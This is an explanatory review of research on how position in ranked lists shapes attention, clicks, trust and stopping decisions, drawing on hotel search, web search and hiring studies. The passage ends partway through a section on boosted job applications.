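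An endless social feed has no last post. Each user stops somewhere different, so any benefit of being the final post they see is spread over many positions. In the Reddit experiment, where each feed ended after ten posts, the tenth post was selected about 40 more times than the ninth, out of some 4,700 selections, a difference that could easily be chance.

The effect helps few applicants in a hiring system. It might help the last of ten candidates on a single screen, but probably not the last of 300. It doesn't help the candidates just above the last one, who are nearly as far from the top but aren't in a position that attracts attention.

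### Looking up the ranking

In the alerts and menus, people mostly responded to an option's position on the page. In a ranking, they can also see that someone came third or ninth, and this affects their attention even when the order on the page is reversed.

Weingarten, Davidai and Barasch (2022), in *Who's on first?*, studied people who were in the ranking themselves. In one experiment, 618 people solved picture puzzles and were then falsely told that they had come sixth out of eleven. They could see each competitor's score only while holding the cursor over it. On average they spent 8.0 seconds on the five people above them, almost 30% more than the 6.2 seconds they spent on the five below (d = 0.29, a fairly small effect). The result was the same whether the winners were on the left or the right of the screen, and in a further experiment people still looked at the winners more when they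 were at the bottom. So rank itself attracts attention, apart from any habit of reading from the top.

First place attracted much more attention than last (d = 0.51), but the participant's immediate neighbours, in fifth and seventh, got about as much attention as each other. The typical participant also spent about a quarter longer on the person in last place than on the one in tenth, a faint bottom-position effect that Weingarten and colleagues didn't test.

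Memory followed a similar pattern. The researchers asked 320 fans of American college basketball to name the teams in their team's section of a tournament. The fans recalled 29% of the teams ranked above their own and 7% of those ranked below, a very large gap (d = 0.99), but top teams also get more media coverage. A controlled version with 260 people avoided that problem by using invented competitors identified only by home state. On average, participants recognised 0.93 of the four competitors above them and 0.75 of the four below, a real but much smaller difference (d = 0.18).

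The gap in memory also depends on where people stand themselves. In another experiment, 564 people learned that they had come 5th, 25th or 45th in a competition with 49 places, and later tried to recall the four competitors just above them and the four just below:

| Participant's own place | Recalled from the four above | Recalled from the four below |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| 25th | 0.58 | 0.57 |
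| 45th | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Only the people near the top remembered more of the competitors above them than below them. People in 45th place remembered more of those below, but the difference was not significant. Memory for the competitors below was the same in all three groups, so a high rank seems to make people pay more attention to those above them without reducing their attention to those below.

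This attention can affect decisions. In one study, 505 participants imagined they were in an investment contest and chose one of two funds to add to their portfolio, one of which would have left them poorly diversified. When the top two competitors held the riskier fund, 49% of participants chose it. When the bottom two held it and the top two held the safer one, only 21% did. Attention may not fully explain this result, because some participants may have taken the leaders' choices as evidence that a fund was good. All of these people were also comparing themselves with rivals, while an employer reading a list of applicants isn't in the ranking, so the findings may not transfer directly to hiring.

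### Third of 12 or sixth of 24?

People also judge a stated rank mainly by its distance from the top. In *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations*, Barnea, Moon and Silverman (2026) asked participants to choose between an employee ranked 3rd of 12 and one ranked 6th of 24. Both are in the top quarter, but people preferred the one ranked third. They found the same preference for the shorter list across eight preregistered experiments, whose plans they had publicly fixed in advance.

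Bocconi University's *Second out of 8 or Fourth out of 16?*, a summary of the research, reports more than 4,400 participants in total. They included managers with hiring experience, who favoured the employee from the shorter list even when they saw both side by side. In an experiment where people made a real choice between two black pens, most took the one described as 2nd of 8 over the one described as 4th of 16.

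Barnea and colleagues propose that people count the places above an option and neglect those below it. By this account, people focus on the third-placed employee being two places from the top and the sixth-placed employee being five. They give less weight to the fact that the sixth-placed employee outperformed 18 colleagues, while the third-placed employee outperformed nine.

Vanderbilt University's *Why Shorter Lists Win* describes the preference for options from shorter lists as a failure to treat equivalent ranks as equivalent. That is slightly too harsh, because the ranks are not quite equal. An employee who is 3rd of 12 has beaten 9 of 11 colleagues (82%), while one who is 6th of 24 has beaten 18 of 23 (78%). The gap is wider for the pens, at 86% and 80%. Someone who compared the options this way would have a small but legitimate reason to prefer the shorter list. An experiment with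 water bottles is better evidence of a mistake, because people preferred the bottle from the shorter list even though its percentile was worse.

Ten studies by Vivian Jieru Xie and colleagues, described in NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings*, seem at first to find the opposite. The researchers kept the rank the same and changed only the length of the list. People rated the same three films more highly when they led a "Top 20" list than when they made up a "Top 3" list. A campus bakery sold more of its most popular pastry when it displayed its top 20 sellers instead of its top five, although the pastry ranked first out of more than 30 either way.

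The two findings are compatible. People appear to give some credit for a longer list, but not enough to make up for a rank number twice as large. 3rd of 20 looks better to them than 3rd of 3, but they still strongly prefer 3rd of 12 to 6th of 24, even though both are a quarter of the way down the list.

Barnea and colleagues tested two ways to correct this. The first, stating how many options ranked below the one in question (for example, that an employee had outperformed 18 others), weakened the preference for the shorter list. The second was to emphasise relative position. According to Bocconi University, managers who saw percentiles instead of raw ranks no longer preferred the employee from the shorter list. The researchers also suggest counting down from the bottom, as a chart show does when it starts with song number ten, so that people notice how many options rank below the leaders.

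Percentiles are easy to add, and they should help anyone who compares people from teams of different sizes. They don't account for how strong each team is, so someone in the top quarter of a weak team may be worse than someone in the bottom half of a strong one. They change very little within a single list, because the order stays the same.

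## Does a high position change what people look at, or what they think of it?

A high position mostly changes which options people open. In a large experiment on the travel site Expedia, hotels near the top of a randomly ordered list got far more clicks, but people who opened a hotel's page were about equally likely to book it wherever it had appeared. In experiments with search results, ranking a result higher also brought it more clicks but did not make people trust it more. The order of a list can still change people's opinions by influencing what they read.

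### What happens after the click

If position affects only attention, it should stop mattering once someone has opened an option. Suppose 10% of customers open a hotel when it is at the top of the list and 4% open it when it is further down, and in both cases a fifth of those who open it book it. Then 2% of all customers book the hotel when it is at the top and 0.8% when it is further down, only because more people open it at the top. If a high position also made the hotel seem better, perhaps because customers took it as a recommendation, a larger share of those who open it should book when it is at the top.

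*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) checked this with 166,036 hotel searches on Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. For a randomly chosen 31% of these searches, Expedia listed the hotels in random order. The list showed each hotel's price, star rating and review score, among other things. Clicking on a hotel opened a page with more pictures and customer reviews, where the customer could book.

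The table shows how hotels in the random lists did compared with those in 21st place or lower, after adjusting for price, stars, reviews and other recorded features.

| Place in the random list | Chance of a click | Chance that a click led to a booking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | +6.2 points | +0.01 points |
| 6 to 10 | +2.7 points | −0.12 points |
| 11 to 15 | +1.4 points | −0.14 points |
| 16 to 20 | +0.8 points | −0.20 points |

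The differences in the first column are large, given that the average hotel got a click in only about 4% of the searches that displayed it. None of the differences in the second column is statistically significant. About 6.7% of clicks in the random lists led to a booking, and the estimates are consistent with a change of at most about 0.6 percentage points in either direction over 30 places. Higher hotels got more bookings overall, but only because more people clicked on them.

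In Expedia's normal lists, by contrast, Ursu found that a click on the first hotel was 8 percentage points more likely to end in a booking than a click on the last one, even after adjusting for the same features. The random lists had no such gap, so it probably arises because the hotels at the top are better, including in ways not recorded in the data, and not because of their position.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it included far more searches that ended in a booking than a representative sample would have. This sampling rules out comparing total bookings between the random and normal lists, but it shouldn't much affect comparisons between positions within the random lists. The results may not apply to people who looked at a random list and left without clicking, because the data excludes them.

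A flat booking rate is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks. If opening a low-placed hotel takes more effort, people may do it only when the hotel looks unusually promising or when they are determined to book something. Clicks on lower hotels would then lead to bookings more often. In a field experiment with an online retailer's search adverts, *Location Location Location* (Agarwal, Hosanagar and Smith) found that lower adverts got fewer clicks, but a larger share of those clicks ended in a purchase. If something similar happened on Expedia, it could have cancelled out a small boost to people's opinion of the top hotels and left the rate flat. A large boost is harder to reconcile with the data.

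### What one place is worth

To estimate the dollar value of position, Ursu modeled a customer who opens hotel pages one at a time. Suppose that, from the list alone, the customer expects a hotel to be worth $100 more than its price. The hotel's page will reveal details that are equally likely to raise or lower that value by $40. Opening the page takes effort that the customer would pay $2 to avoid.

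The model, which follows a solution that Weitzman published in 1979, gives each unopened hotel a reservation value. This is how good the customer's best option so far would have to be for opening this hotel to be only just worthwhile. In the example, the reservation value *z* is the solution to

½ × (140 − z) = 2

which is $136. With a $132 hotel already in hand, the customer should open this one, since there is an even chance of gaining $8 for $2 of effort. With a $138 hotel in hand, they should stop. The best strategy is to open hotels in order of their reservation values, and to stop when the best one found so far beats the reservation value of everything unopened.

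Ursu assumed that the effort of opening a hotel's page changes with the hotel's place in the list, and used clicks and bookings from the random lists to estimate how much that effort rises with each place down. In the published version of *The Power of Rankings*, the average position effect is $1.92 per place, which is small compared with an average room price of about $160 a night. Earlier studies without random lists produced estimates as high as $35, probably because better hotels were nearer the top and part of the effect of their quality was counted as an effect of position.

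### Which hotels gain most from a high place?

The $1.92 is an average, and some hotels gain much more from a high place than others. Greminger (2021), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used the same random lists to estimate how much each kind of hotel gains from moving up. For the average hotel, moving up one place raises the chance of a click by 0.14 percentage points and the chance of a booking by 0.008 points. Moving from the middle to the top of a typical list of 26 hotels therefore adds about 1.8 points to the chance of a click and 0.1 points to the chance of a booking. Each gain is around 40% of the average click or booking rate.

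Cheap hotels gain the most from a higher position. With other features held at their average, each place higher adds 0.19 points in clicks for a hotel cheaper than 90% of the others and less than 0.07 for one more expensive than 90%. The gain in bookings is 0.013 points for the cheaper hotel and about 0.0025 for the more expensive one. Hotels with more appealing features overall also tend to gain more clicks, typically over 0.2 points among the most appealing and about 0.05 among the least.

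The click formula would predict this if position mainly affects examination. With the examination rates from the earlier example (0.9 in a high place and 0.3 in a low one), moving up raises the click rate by 30 percentage points for a hotel that appeals to half of the people who examine it, but by only 6 points for one that appeals to a tenth of them. Both hotels triple their clicks, but the more appealing one gains five times as many because most of the extra people who examine the other hotel don't want it.

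The pattern could have been the opposite if people easily spotted bargains at the bottom of the list, because a good cheap hotel would then benefit less from a high place. Greminger points to studies of search advertising in which smaller or less prominent advertisers gained more from a high place than others did. This is probably because people who already know a brand will look for it wherever it is listed, whereas few people arrive at Expedia with a particular hotel in mind.

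Expensive hotels earn a platform more commission per booking, which is a reason to put them first, but a high position brings them few extra bookings. In Greminger's simulations, even a ranking designed to maximise Expedia's revenue placed hotels that customers would like near the top, and it left customers better off than either a random ranking or Expedia's own.

### Is it effort, or do people expect less lower down?

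People may open fewer low-ranked options because reaching them takes work, or because they believe the ranking places worse options lower. Both reasons affect whether people click, so finding the same booking rate after a click at every position doesn't show which reason applies.

The hotel with the $136 reservation value shows why the two effects are so hard to separate. Its reservation value falls to $132 if the effort of opening it rises from $2 to $4. It also falls to $132 if the effort stays at $2 but the customer expects the hidden part to be worth $4 less on average because the hotel is low in the list, so the customer behaves the same way in both cases.

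Ursu tried to separate the effect on what people look at from the effect on what they think of it, using an advert that Expedia placed fifth in most searches. The advert was an "opaque offer", a discounted room in an unnamed hotel. It pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth place, but there were still four hotels above it, so Ursu argues that customers had no reason to expect less of it. Customers were about two percentage points less likely to click on the hotel when the advert was there, and Ursu concludes that position affects clicks through the effort of searching.

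That drop is suspiciously large for a single place. Between the top five places and the next five, clicks fell by only about 0.7 points per place. Some customers may have clicked on the advert instead, which the data don't record. Others may judge a hotel by how far down the page it is, without checking how many of the entries above it are hotels.

Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, isolated effort more directly by telling people that the order was random. In their first experiment, 961 participants each played ten rounds of a simple shopping game. In each round, they chose one of ten products, each worth a visible bonus averaging 20 points plus a hidden bonus averaging 40. Clicking on a product revealed its hidden bonus and cost one point. Participants earned $1 for every 400 points.

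Two groups got a random order, but only one was told it was random. A third group got an informative order, with larger hidden bonuses generally nearer the top, and had to learn this from experience.

People who knew that the order was random still clicked more on the higher products. Each step down the list reduced their clicks about as much as a loss of 0.3 points from the visible bonus. Since position gave no information about the products, this must reflect effort or a habit of reading from the top. When the order was informative, each step had the same effect as a loss of 0.55 points. Fong and colleagues estimate that in this group, effort explains 35% of the gap in clicks between first and tenth place, and beliefs the other 65%.

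The 65% comes from one game in which the order was quite a good guide, so it is weak evidence of the share on Expedia or Google. Participants didn't seem to start with any beliefs about position. Those who got a random order without being told behaved much like those who knew the order was random, and the third group's stronger preference for the top developed only as they played.

In a second experiment with 3,533 people, the researchers gave some participants an informative order for five or ten rounds, then switched to a random one without telling them. These participants kept favouring the top products for several rounds after the switch. Customers who got Expedia's random lists were in a similar situation, since many had presumably used its normal lists before and had no sign that the order had changed. Some of the $1.92 may therefore reflect an expectation that higher-ranked options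 are better, rather than the effort of searching further down the list.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Glick and colleagues conclude that rank affects clicks on web results partly by directing attention, but mainly because people rely on the search engine's reputation in place of the individual website's. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search*, an experiment in a simulated online shop, found that display adverts changed beliefs about a product's price and quality even when the text mentioned neither, but that most of the adverts' effect came from visibility. Shoppers probably rely more on rank when they know little about the options and have reason to trust whoever arranged them.

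### What happens when the ranker changes?

The answer matters most for predicting how people will respond to a new ranker. Scrolling to twentieth place takes the same effort whatever is there, but people can revise their belief that higher-ranked options are better. If a shop reversed its list so that the worst products came first, customers who opened the top ones only to save effort would keep doing so, while customers who trusted the ranking would gradually learn to look elsewhere.

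Fong and colleagues simulated a less extreme version in which a platform moves the two products with the lowest hidden bonuses to the top, as a shop might do with its own poor but profitable goods. A model in which effort caused the whole position effect predicted that customers would lose 3.3% of the value they get from shopping, compared with 0.84% in a model that let them learn.

This is reassuring only where people can learn. Players of the game saw a product's hidden bonus as soon as they clicked, and they played up to 15 rounds in one sitting. Someone who books two hotels a year gets much less feedback and may never find out that a better one was in 15th place. Fong and colleagues also acknowledge that making the visible and hidden bonuses unrelated was a simplification. In a real shop, the visible features often give some clue to the hidden ones, so customers would not have to rely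 on position alone.

### Do people trust higher results more?

Booking a hotel is an indirect sign of what someone thinks of it. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, asked people directly what they thought of search results. Across three online experiments, 3,196 people in the United States each saw an imitation search page with ten results for a question about Covid-19, such as whether the vaccines were safe for children. The accurate results were in random order, and for some participants a false result replaced one of the top three. Participants clicked on the result they would use to answer the question, then rated the trustworthiness of one or more results on a five-point scale. The page stayed in view during the rating so that they could see each result's rank.

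Each step down the page reduced an accurate result's odds of being clicked by 16%. If that rate holds at every step, the odds in tenth place are about a fifth of those in first. But trust in accurate results didn't vary detectably with rank, whether or not participants had clicked on them.

The second experiment is the most informative because it replaced the well-known medical websites with ones that few people had heard of. If people use rank as a substitute for knowledge, it should matter most when they don't recognise the sources. The average trust rating for accurate results fell from 3.41 to 2.81, so participants apparently noticed the change, but rank still made no difference to trust. It also made no difference in the third experiment, which used questions on which medical sources disagreed.

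Participants trusted the results they had clicked on about 0.7 points more than the others. They also clicked more on high-ranked results, so a researcher who recorded only clicks might wrongly infer that a high rank had made those results seem more trustworthy.

False results got few clicks and little trust even when ranked first, but they were blatantly false. For the first two experiments, the researchers chose those that people in a trial run most often identified as false. Rank might have more effect when the error is subtle. Asking people to rate a source may also make them think harder about it than they normally would.

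People can click on the first result without thinking more highly of it, so these findings need not conflict with the trust bias in the eye-tracking studies, where students favoured the top result even in some cases where judges preferred the second. A click commits people to very little, and in the Covid-19 experiments nearly every result was good enough, so they had little reason to look past the first acceptable one. Participants in the Reddit experiment also chose higher posts more often without rating them as more trustworthy. Trust in the ranker may influence which result people try first, but matter less once they have something better to judge by.

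### Can a biased order change opinions?

Even if people don't trust a result more for being at the top, a biased results page can change what they think about the subject. Williams-Ceci and colleagues cite an experiment by Epstein and others in which biased search results affected how much people trusted political candidates, though a warning about the bias could reduce the effect. They also cite Song and Jiang, who found that people who saw more false results made more inaccurate medical decisions. The second finding doesn't isolate the effect of order, because pages with more false results also differ in content.

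Attention alone could explain how a biased order changes opinions without changing trust. Suppose a page lists six articles about a candidate, three favourable and three critical, and a reader opens only the top three. The reader sees only favourable articles or only critical ones, depending on which are ranked first. This could lead to very different views of the candidate, even if the reader trusts each article as much as they would anywhere else on the page. The Covid-19 experiments couldn't detect this effect because they measured trust in individual results, not what people came to believe about vaccines.

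Attention may not fully explain the effect of a high position. In the experiment with AI summaries of Amazon reviews, everyone read both texts, but the summary still had more influence when it came first, though the reviews did not. If the reader opened all six articles, much of the bias would probably disappear, but the ones they read first might still count for more.

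## When is it reasonable to ignore the lower ranks?

It is reasonable to stop reading a ranked list when the average gain from checking another option is smaller than the time and effort it takes. Suppose the best option someone has found so far is worth 70 points to them, and checking another takes time and effort equivalent to 3 points. If the next option has a 20% chance of being worth 90 and is otherwise no better than what they have, checking it gains 20 points one time in five, or 4 on average, so they should continue. Further down the list, where the chance has fallen to 5%, checking an option gains only 1 point on average, so they should stop.

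### What moves the stopping point

If a person has already found a 70-point option and loses 3 points by looking at another, looking is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a 90-point option is above 15%. The table applies this rule to two invented rankers. Both lists have, on average, about one 90-point option below first place, but the more accurate ranker more often puts it near the top.

| Chance that the option is worth 90 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 | Rank 7 | Rank 8 |
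|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate ranker | 20% | 18% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| More accurate ranker | 48% | 24% | 12% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

People should read to rank 4 on the first list and rank 3 on the second, more accurate list, unless they find a 90 sooner. If each look deducts only 1 point, they should read all of the first list and stop at rank 5 on the second. But greater accuracy can also justify more reading. If each look deducts 5 points, people should stop at rank 1 on the first list but go on to rank 2 on the second.

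A more accurate ranker also tends to put a better option first, which leaves less to gain from looking further. If the first option is worth 85 points, finding one worth 90 adds only 5. If looking deducts 3 points, it is worthwhile only when the chance of finding the better option is at least 60%.

People who stop at the right point can still miss something better. Someone who reaches rank 4 on the less accurate list without finding a 90 has a 37% chance of missing one further down. Reading on would gain them about 7.5 points on average but lose them about 9.9. So people who often miss the best result in an experiment have not necessarily stopped too early.

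Someone choosing several options should read further than someone choosing one. An employer who wants to interview five people only needs the next applicant to be better than the fifth best so far. If the best applicant so far is worth 70 points and the fifth best is worth 50, a 20% chance of finding one worth 90 adds an expected 8 points for this employer, compared with 4 for an employer who wants only one person.

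A low rank is a weaker reason to skip an option when its value is very uncertain, as with an applicant who has had an unusual career. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, describe an example from Weitzman's original paper on search. Option A costs 15 to inspect and is worth either 55 or 100, with equal chances. Option B costs 20 to inspect and has a 20% chance of being worth 240, and is otherwise worth nothing. A ranker that sorts by average value would put A first, because it is worth 77.5 on average against 48 for B, and A is also cheaper to inspect. But the searcher does better to start with B, because finding the 240 makes it unnecessary to inspect A. Starting with B brings 78 points on average after costs, compared with 75 for starting with A and 62.5 for inspecting only A.

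People can tell the ranker more about what they want instead of reading further down the list. In *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) model a shopper who describes their tastes to an AI assistant and then picks from the products it recommends. Both steps take effort. If the shopper leaves a lot unsaid, the assistant has to show more products to cover the possibilities. In an example with 15 relevant product features and plausible assumptions about that effort, the best number of products to show was 15.

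Few people do sums like these. *Searching and stopping*, by Maxwell, Azzopardi and colleagues, reports that searchers find it hard to state their criteria for stopping and usually rely on a sense of what is "good enough". This can work much like the calculation. In Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment in *Search and Satisficing*, most participants looked at options one after another and stopped at the first that reached a certain value. That value changed systematically with the circumstances, although this alone doesn't show that it was the right one.

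### A reader who learns from the page

The examples so far assume that people know the chances before they look. On a real results page, the first few items give some idea of what the rest will be like. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a reader who learns in this way.

In Ma's model, the ranker gives each item a score equal to its true relevance plus random noise, and sorts the items by score. The reader sees the order but not the scores. Looking at an item takes a fixed amount of effort and reveals exactly how relevant it is. The reader can stop at any time and take the best item found so far, or an outside option such as another website. They don't know how good the items on the page are on average, so each look also improves their estimate of the rest.

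Reading from the top is the best order here. Every look costs the same and teaches the reader the same amount about the page, but higher places have better items on average. The only decision left is when to stop, and Ma proves that the best policy is a "standout rule". The reader should stop when

best find − estimated page average ≥ expected advantage of the next place + margin

The best find can be the outside option. The expected advantage is how much better than the page average an item in the next place usually is. The margin allows for the chance that the next item is better than expected, so it is larger when looking takes little effort and when the reader is unsure about the page. The expected advantage and the margin both shrink further down the list, so the best find stands out more easily.

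One of Ma's numerical settings, rescaled to 100 points, illustrates the rule. The reader expects the ten items on a page to be worth 50 on average, but page averages vary with a standard deviation of 10, as do items within a page. Half of the within-page variation in the ranker's scores is noise. The outside option is worth 50, and each look subtracts 1 point. The reader expects the first item to be worth about 59. After seeing it, they should stop if their best find is at least 14.2 points above their new estimate of the page average.

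| Worth of the first item | New estimate of the page average | Expected worth of the second item | Best find minus page average | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 70 | 16.3 | Take the first item |
| 55 | 47 | 53 | 8.0 | Read on |
| 30 | 30 | 37 | 19.6 | Leave for the outside option |

In this setting, the reader should continue after any first item worth between about 38 and 74, because the next one could easily be better. The reader should stop after a first item worth more than that, because it is hard to beat, and after one worth less, because it suggests that the whole page is bad, which makes the outside option more attractive.

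Ma distinguishes three reasons for stopping after one item:

- **Commit:** the first item is so good that looking further isn't worthwhile.
- **Cut losses:** the first item is so bad that the reader gives up on the page.
- **Trust:** the ranker is so accurate that the reader would stop after the first item whatever it turned out to be.

The first two resemble much older rules of thumb. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) traces three such rules to the 1970s: searchers stop when they have found enough, when too many irrelevant results have frustrated them, or at whichever point comes first. Ma's model derives both kinds of stopping from a single calculation.

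The three cases often look the same in a website's records, because in each one a person looks at one item and then leaves. A purchase or booking shows that the person took something, but not whether they would have kept reading if it had been worse. For the same reason, how far people scroll is a poor measure of their satisfaction.

In the model setting above, cutting the penalty for looking from 1 point to 0.3 raises the average number of items the reader looks at from 2.2 to 3.7. Familiarity with the subject matters too. An excellent first item also raises the reader's hopes for the rest of the page, so someone new to the subject may read on because they can't tell whether the item is exceptional or typical.

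The prediction about mediocre items can be used to test the model. In the cascade model and its relatives, a better item can only make stopping more likely, so very poor items should keep people reading the longest. Ma's evidence from real searches is less direct. Using about 1.4 million searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu, Ma trained one ranker on how far people read and another on what they clicked. The first agreed better with expert judgements of relevance, scoring 9.1 against 7.6 on a standard measure that gives more credit for good results near the top. A traditional keyword-matching formula scored higher than both, at 9.5. The comparison suggests that how far people read is a useful signal of quality, but it doesn't show that they stop at the best point.

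Reading depth may be unable to settle that question. Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, study a similar searcher who learns only part of an option's value by opening it. They prove that under one way of dividing up the information, every search pattern that could ever be rational is optimal at once. This division also leaves the searcher as badly off as any other could. A researcher who knows only which options people opened therefore can't infer much about their search costs. Estimates such as Ursu's $1.92 per place on Expedia depend on the assumption that opening a hotel's page reveals everything the customer needs to know.

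### Errors that nobody sees

When users stop early, even for good reason, ranking mistakes take longer to detect, because rankers learn from what people do. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that users can give meaningful feedback only on items they have examined. Suppose a ranker wrongly puts an excellent option in eighth place, and it takes about 100 examinations to reveal the mistake. That takes 10,000 searches if 1% of searchers read that far, but a million if an improved ranker satisfies so many people near the top that only 0.01% do.

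Ma calls this a "winner's curse" and proves an extreme version of it. Once the ranker is accurate enough, every reader stops after the first item, even though a lower one is sometimes better. The people who run the ranker therefore receive no record of its remaining mistakes, although the readers are behaving sensibly and nobody has misused the data.

Readers can also miss ranking mistakes when they read quite far down the list. In Ma's simulation of a weak ranker, readers looked at 6.3 of ten items on average, but in 26% of sessions they never reached the item with the highest expected relevance.

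A very accurate ranker's few remaining mistakes probably matter little to the average searcher, but they can matter much more to whoever they harm. The problem also gets worse when quality changes. If a restaurant in 15th place hires an excellent new chef and nobody opens its page, the ranker gets no new reviews or bookings that would reflect the improvement.

Records of past choices can even make a better ranker look worse. Companies often test a new ranker by checking whether it ranks the items people chose in the past near the top. If it finds a good item that the old ranker never showed, nobody could have chosen that item, so the test counts it as a miss. *Distributional Approximate Nearest Neighbour Search for Uncertainty-Aware Retrieval* (2026) gives this as a reason not to assume that a small drop in such scores means the new ranker is worse.

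The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing people some options that the ranker would otherwise leave out or put too low to be seen. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that reserves part of a platform's traffic for new items, which compete for it only with one another. Without this, a model trained on past engagement would tend to favour items that are already popular. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) looks for candidates among products that the shopping site Taobao's ranker scored highly for a user but never showed them.

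Exploration makes some people's lists worse, but the cost can be low, as it was when Thumbtack swapped pairs of search results.

Attention alone doesn't always correct a ranking mistake. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) simulates a feed of scientific papers that includes good work by an unorthodox newcomer. Adding exploration to the feed raised the chance that the newcomer's papers got at least five early reads from 15% to 59%. But the newcomer's work wasn't recognized any sooner, because the other simulated researchers took a year to see that it was good.

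### When a better ranking makes others worse off

A more accurate ranking can help its user but harm other people. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) models an employer who picks one candidate to interview from a noisy ranking. The employer also knows which candidates already have jobs. Those candidates are less likely to accept an offer, but they tend to be better, since other firms have hired them.

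In the main model, one candidate is a star and the rest are equally good. If the ranking is reasonably accurate, a simple strategy is close to the best possible. The employer decides whether to favour employed or available candidates, then takes the highest-ranked one of that kind within a certain distance of the top. If there isn't one, they take the candidate in first place.

One of their examples has ten candidates, of whom only the star is worth hiring. Suppose the top three are all available and the fourth is employed. The star is 3.7 times as likely to be ranked first as fourth, but being employed rather than available makes a candidate about 6.5 times as likely to be the star, so the fourth candidate is about 1.8 times as likely as the first to be the star. Employed candidates may decline an offer, which makes them worth only two thirds as much to the employer, but the fourth is still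 worth about 1.2 times as much as the first. If the highest-ranked employed candidate were in fifth place instead, the employer should pick the top candidate. People with relevant information that the ranking doesn't use therefore have good reason to read further down than people without it.

As the ranking becomes more accurate, the employer has less reason to go down the list and always does at least as well as before. But an employer who prefers available candidates will more often interview someone who already has a job. This is because the best candidates, who are more often employed, appear nearer the top, and the employer doesn't go as far down the list to find someone available.

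This could reduce social welfare if unemployed people benefit more from an interview. Suppose an interview is worth 10 points to an unemployed candidate and 4 to an employed one, and the employer gains 2 points from the better ranking. If the interview goes to the employed candidate instead of the unemployed one, their combined benefit, including the employer's, falls by 4 points. Donahue and colleagues don't model how much candidates benefit, and they note that employed candidates could also gain by using a rival offer to negotiate higher pay. Their result shows that a loss is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

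The same employer may also pick the top candidate less often as the ranking improves, because that candidate is more likely to already have a job. A company that judges its ranker by how often employers choose the first candidate could then mistake an improvement for a failure.

Good advice can even make the user's decisions worse. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study people who receive AI advice and then decide how much more information to gather, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient.

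| Type of patient | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild case | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe case | 10% | +3 |

Without AI, the doctor runs tests, and the resulting decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average. Subtracting 0.244 for the effort of testing leaves 0.120. Suppose an AI system identifies severe cases perfectly but can't distinguish between the other two types. The doctor treats the severe cases. Treating the rest would probably do harm, and further tests no longer seem worth the effort, so the doctor sends everyone else home, including patients with mild cases who would have benefited from treatment. The decisions are now worth 0.300, 17.6% less than the decisions made without AI.

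The doctor is still better off overall, having avoided all the effort of testing. The decisions get worse because the doctor weighs that effort against the benefits of testing, while a patient would care only about the decision. Misplaced trust isn't the cause, since the advice is entirely correct and the doctor interprets it perfectly.

Under the costs that Chen and colleagues assume, advice can't be worse than none when there are only two possibilities, such as whether a single applicant is suitable. That guarantee doesn't cover a list of several applicants, which involves many more possibilities. Where harm is possible, moderately informative advice can be worse than none, but advice that reveals everything is always best. A ranking can do similar harm if it makes an employer confident enough to stop reading applications but isn't accurate enough to replace what they would have learned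 from them.

### Where this defence of stopping falls short

The calculations that justify ignoring the lower ranks depend on people knowing roughly how accurate the ranker is. Ma's reader has learned from experience how much better higher-ranked options tend to be, and the employer in Donahue and colleagues' model knows how often the best candidate is ranked first. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that real firms have only estimates and may, for example, overrate their appeal to candidates who already have jobs.

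Someone who thinks the next option has a 5% chance of being worth 90, when the true chance is 20%, will skip it even though looking would gain them 4 points on average and take only 3 points' worth of effort. They may never discover the mistake, because they would have to look at the options they skip. An employer who never opens an application ranked below 20th could be wrong about those applicants for years.

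The calculations also count only what the chooser gains and loses. By skipping an application with a 5% chance of being a 90, an employer gives up 1 point on average and saves 3, while the applicant loses any chance of the job. But a person hired from 12th place takes the job from another applicant, who may lose just as much, so this loss doesn't mean that the employer should read everything. It does matter whether the same people keep losing. An applicant whom one ranker underrates will probably do better elsewhere if other employers use rankers that make different mistakes. If they all use the same ranker, each employer may be right to stop at tenth place, but none of them will read the application of a good candidate in 12th.

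## How do employers choose from a ranked list of candidates?

Employers choose from the top of a ranked list more often than the candidates' quality alone would explain. In the largest experiment, moving applicants to the top got them more interviews and jobs, but didn't detectably improve their chances of being hired once they had an interview. Ranking a disadvantaged group higher usually gets more of its members chosen, though employers may still pass them over for other reasons.

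### Paying for a place at the top

*Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) studied a large online marketplace where employers post remote jobs such as programming, design and writing. A job drew about 20 applications on average, which the platform's algorithm ranked. About 3% of applications led to a hire. For five weeks in autumn 2021, workers could "boost" an application by bidding for one of three places at the top of the employer's list. The experiment covered about 107,000 employers and 3.7 million applications.

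Boosted applications might do better for three reasons. The workers who pay may be stronger or keener (self-selection), employers see their applications first (position), and a label shows employers that they paid (disclosure). To separate these effects, the platform randomly assigned each employer to one of four versions of the list. Workers didn't know which version an employer saw. The table shows how often applications led to a hire.

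| What the employer saw | Ordinary applications | Boosted applications | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual order, with no sign of boosting | 1.50% | 3.02% | 1.52 points |
| Boosted applications at the top, without a label | 1.31% | 3.72% | 2.41 points |
| Boosted applications at the top, labelled "Highly Interested" | 1.29% | 3.93% | 2.64 points |
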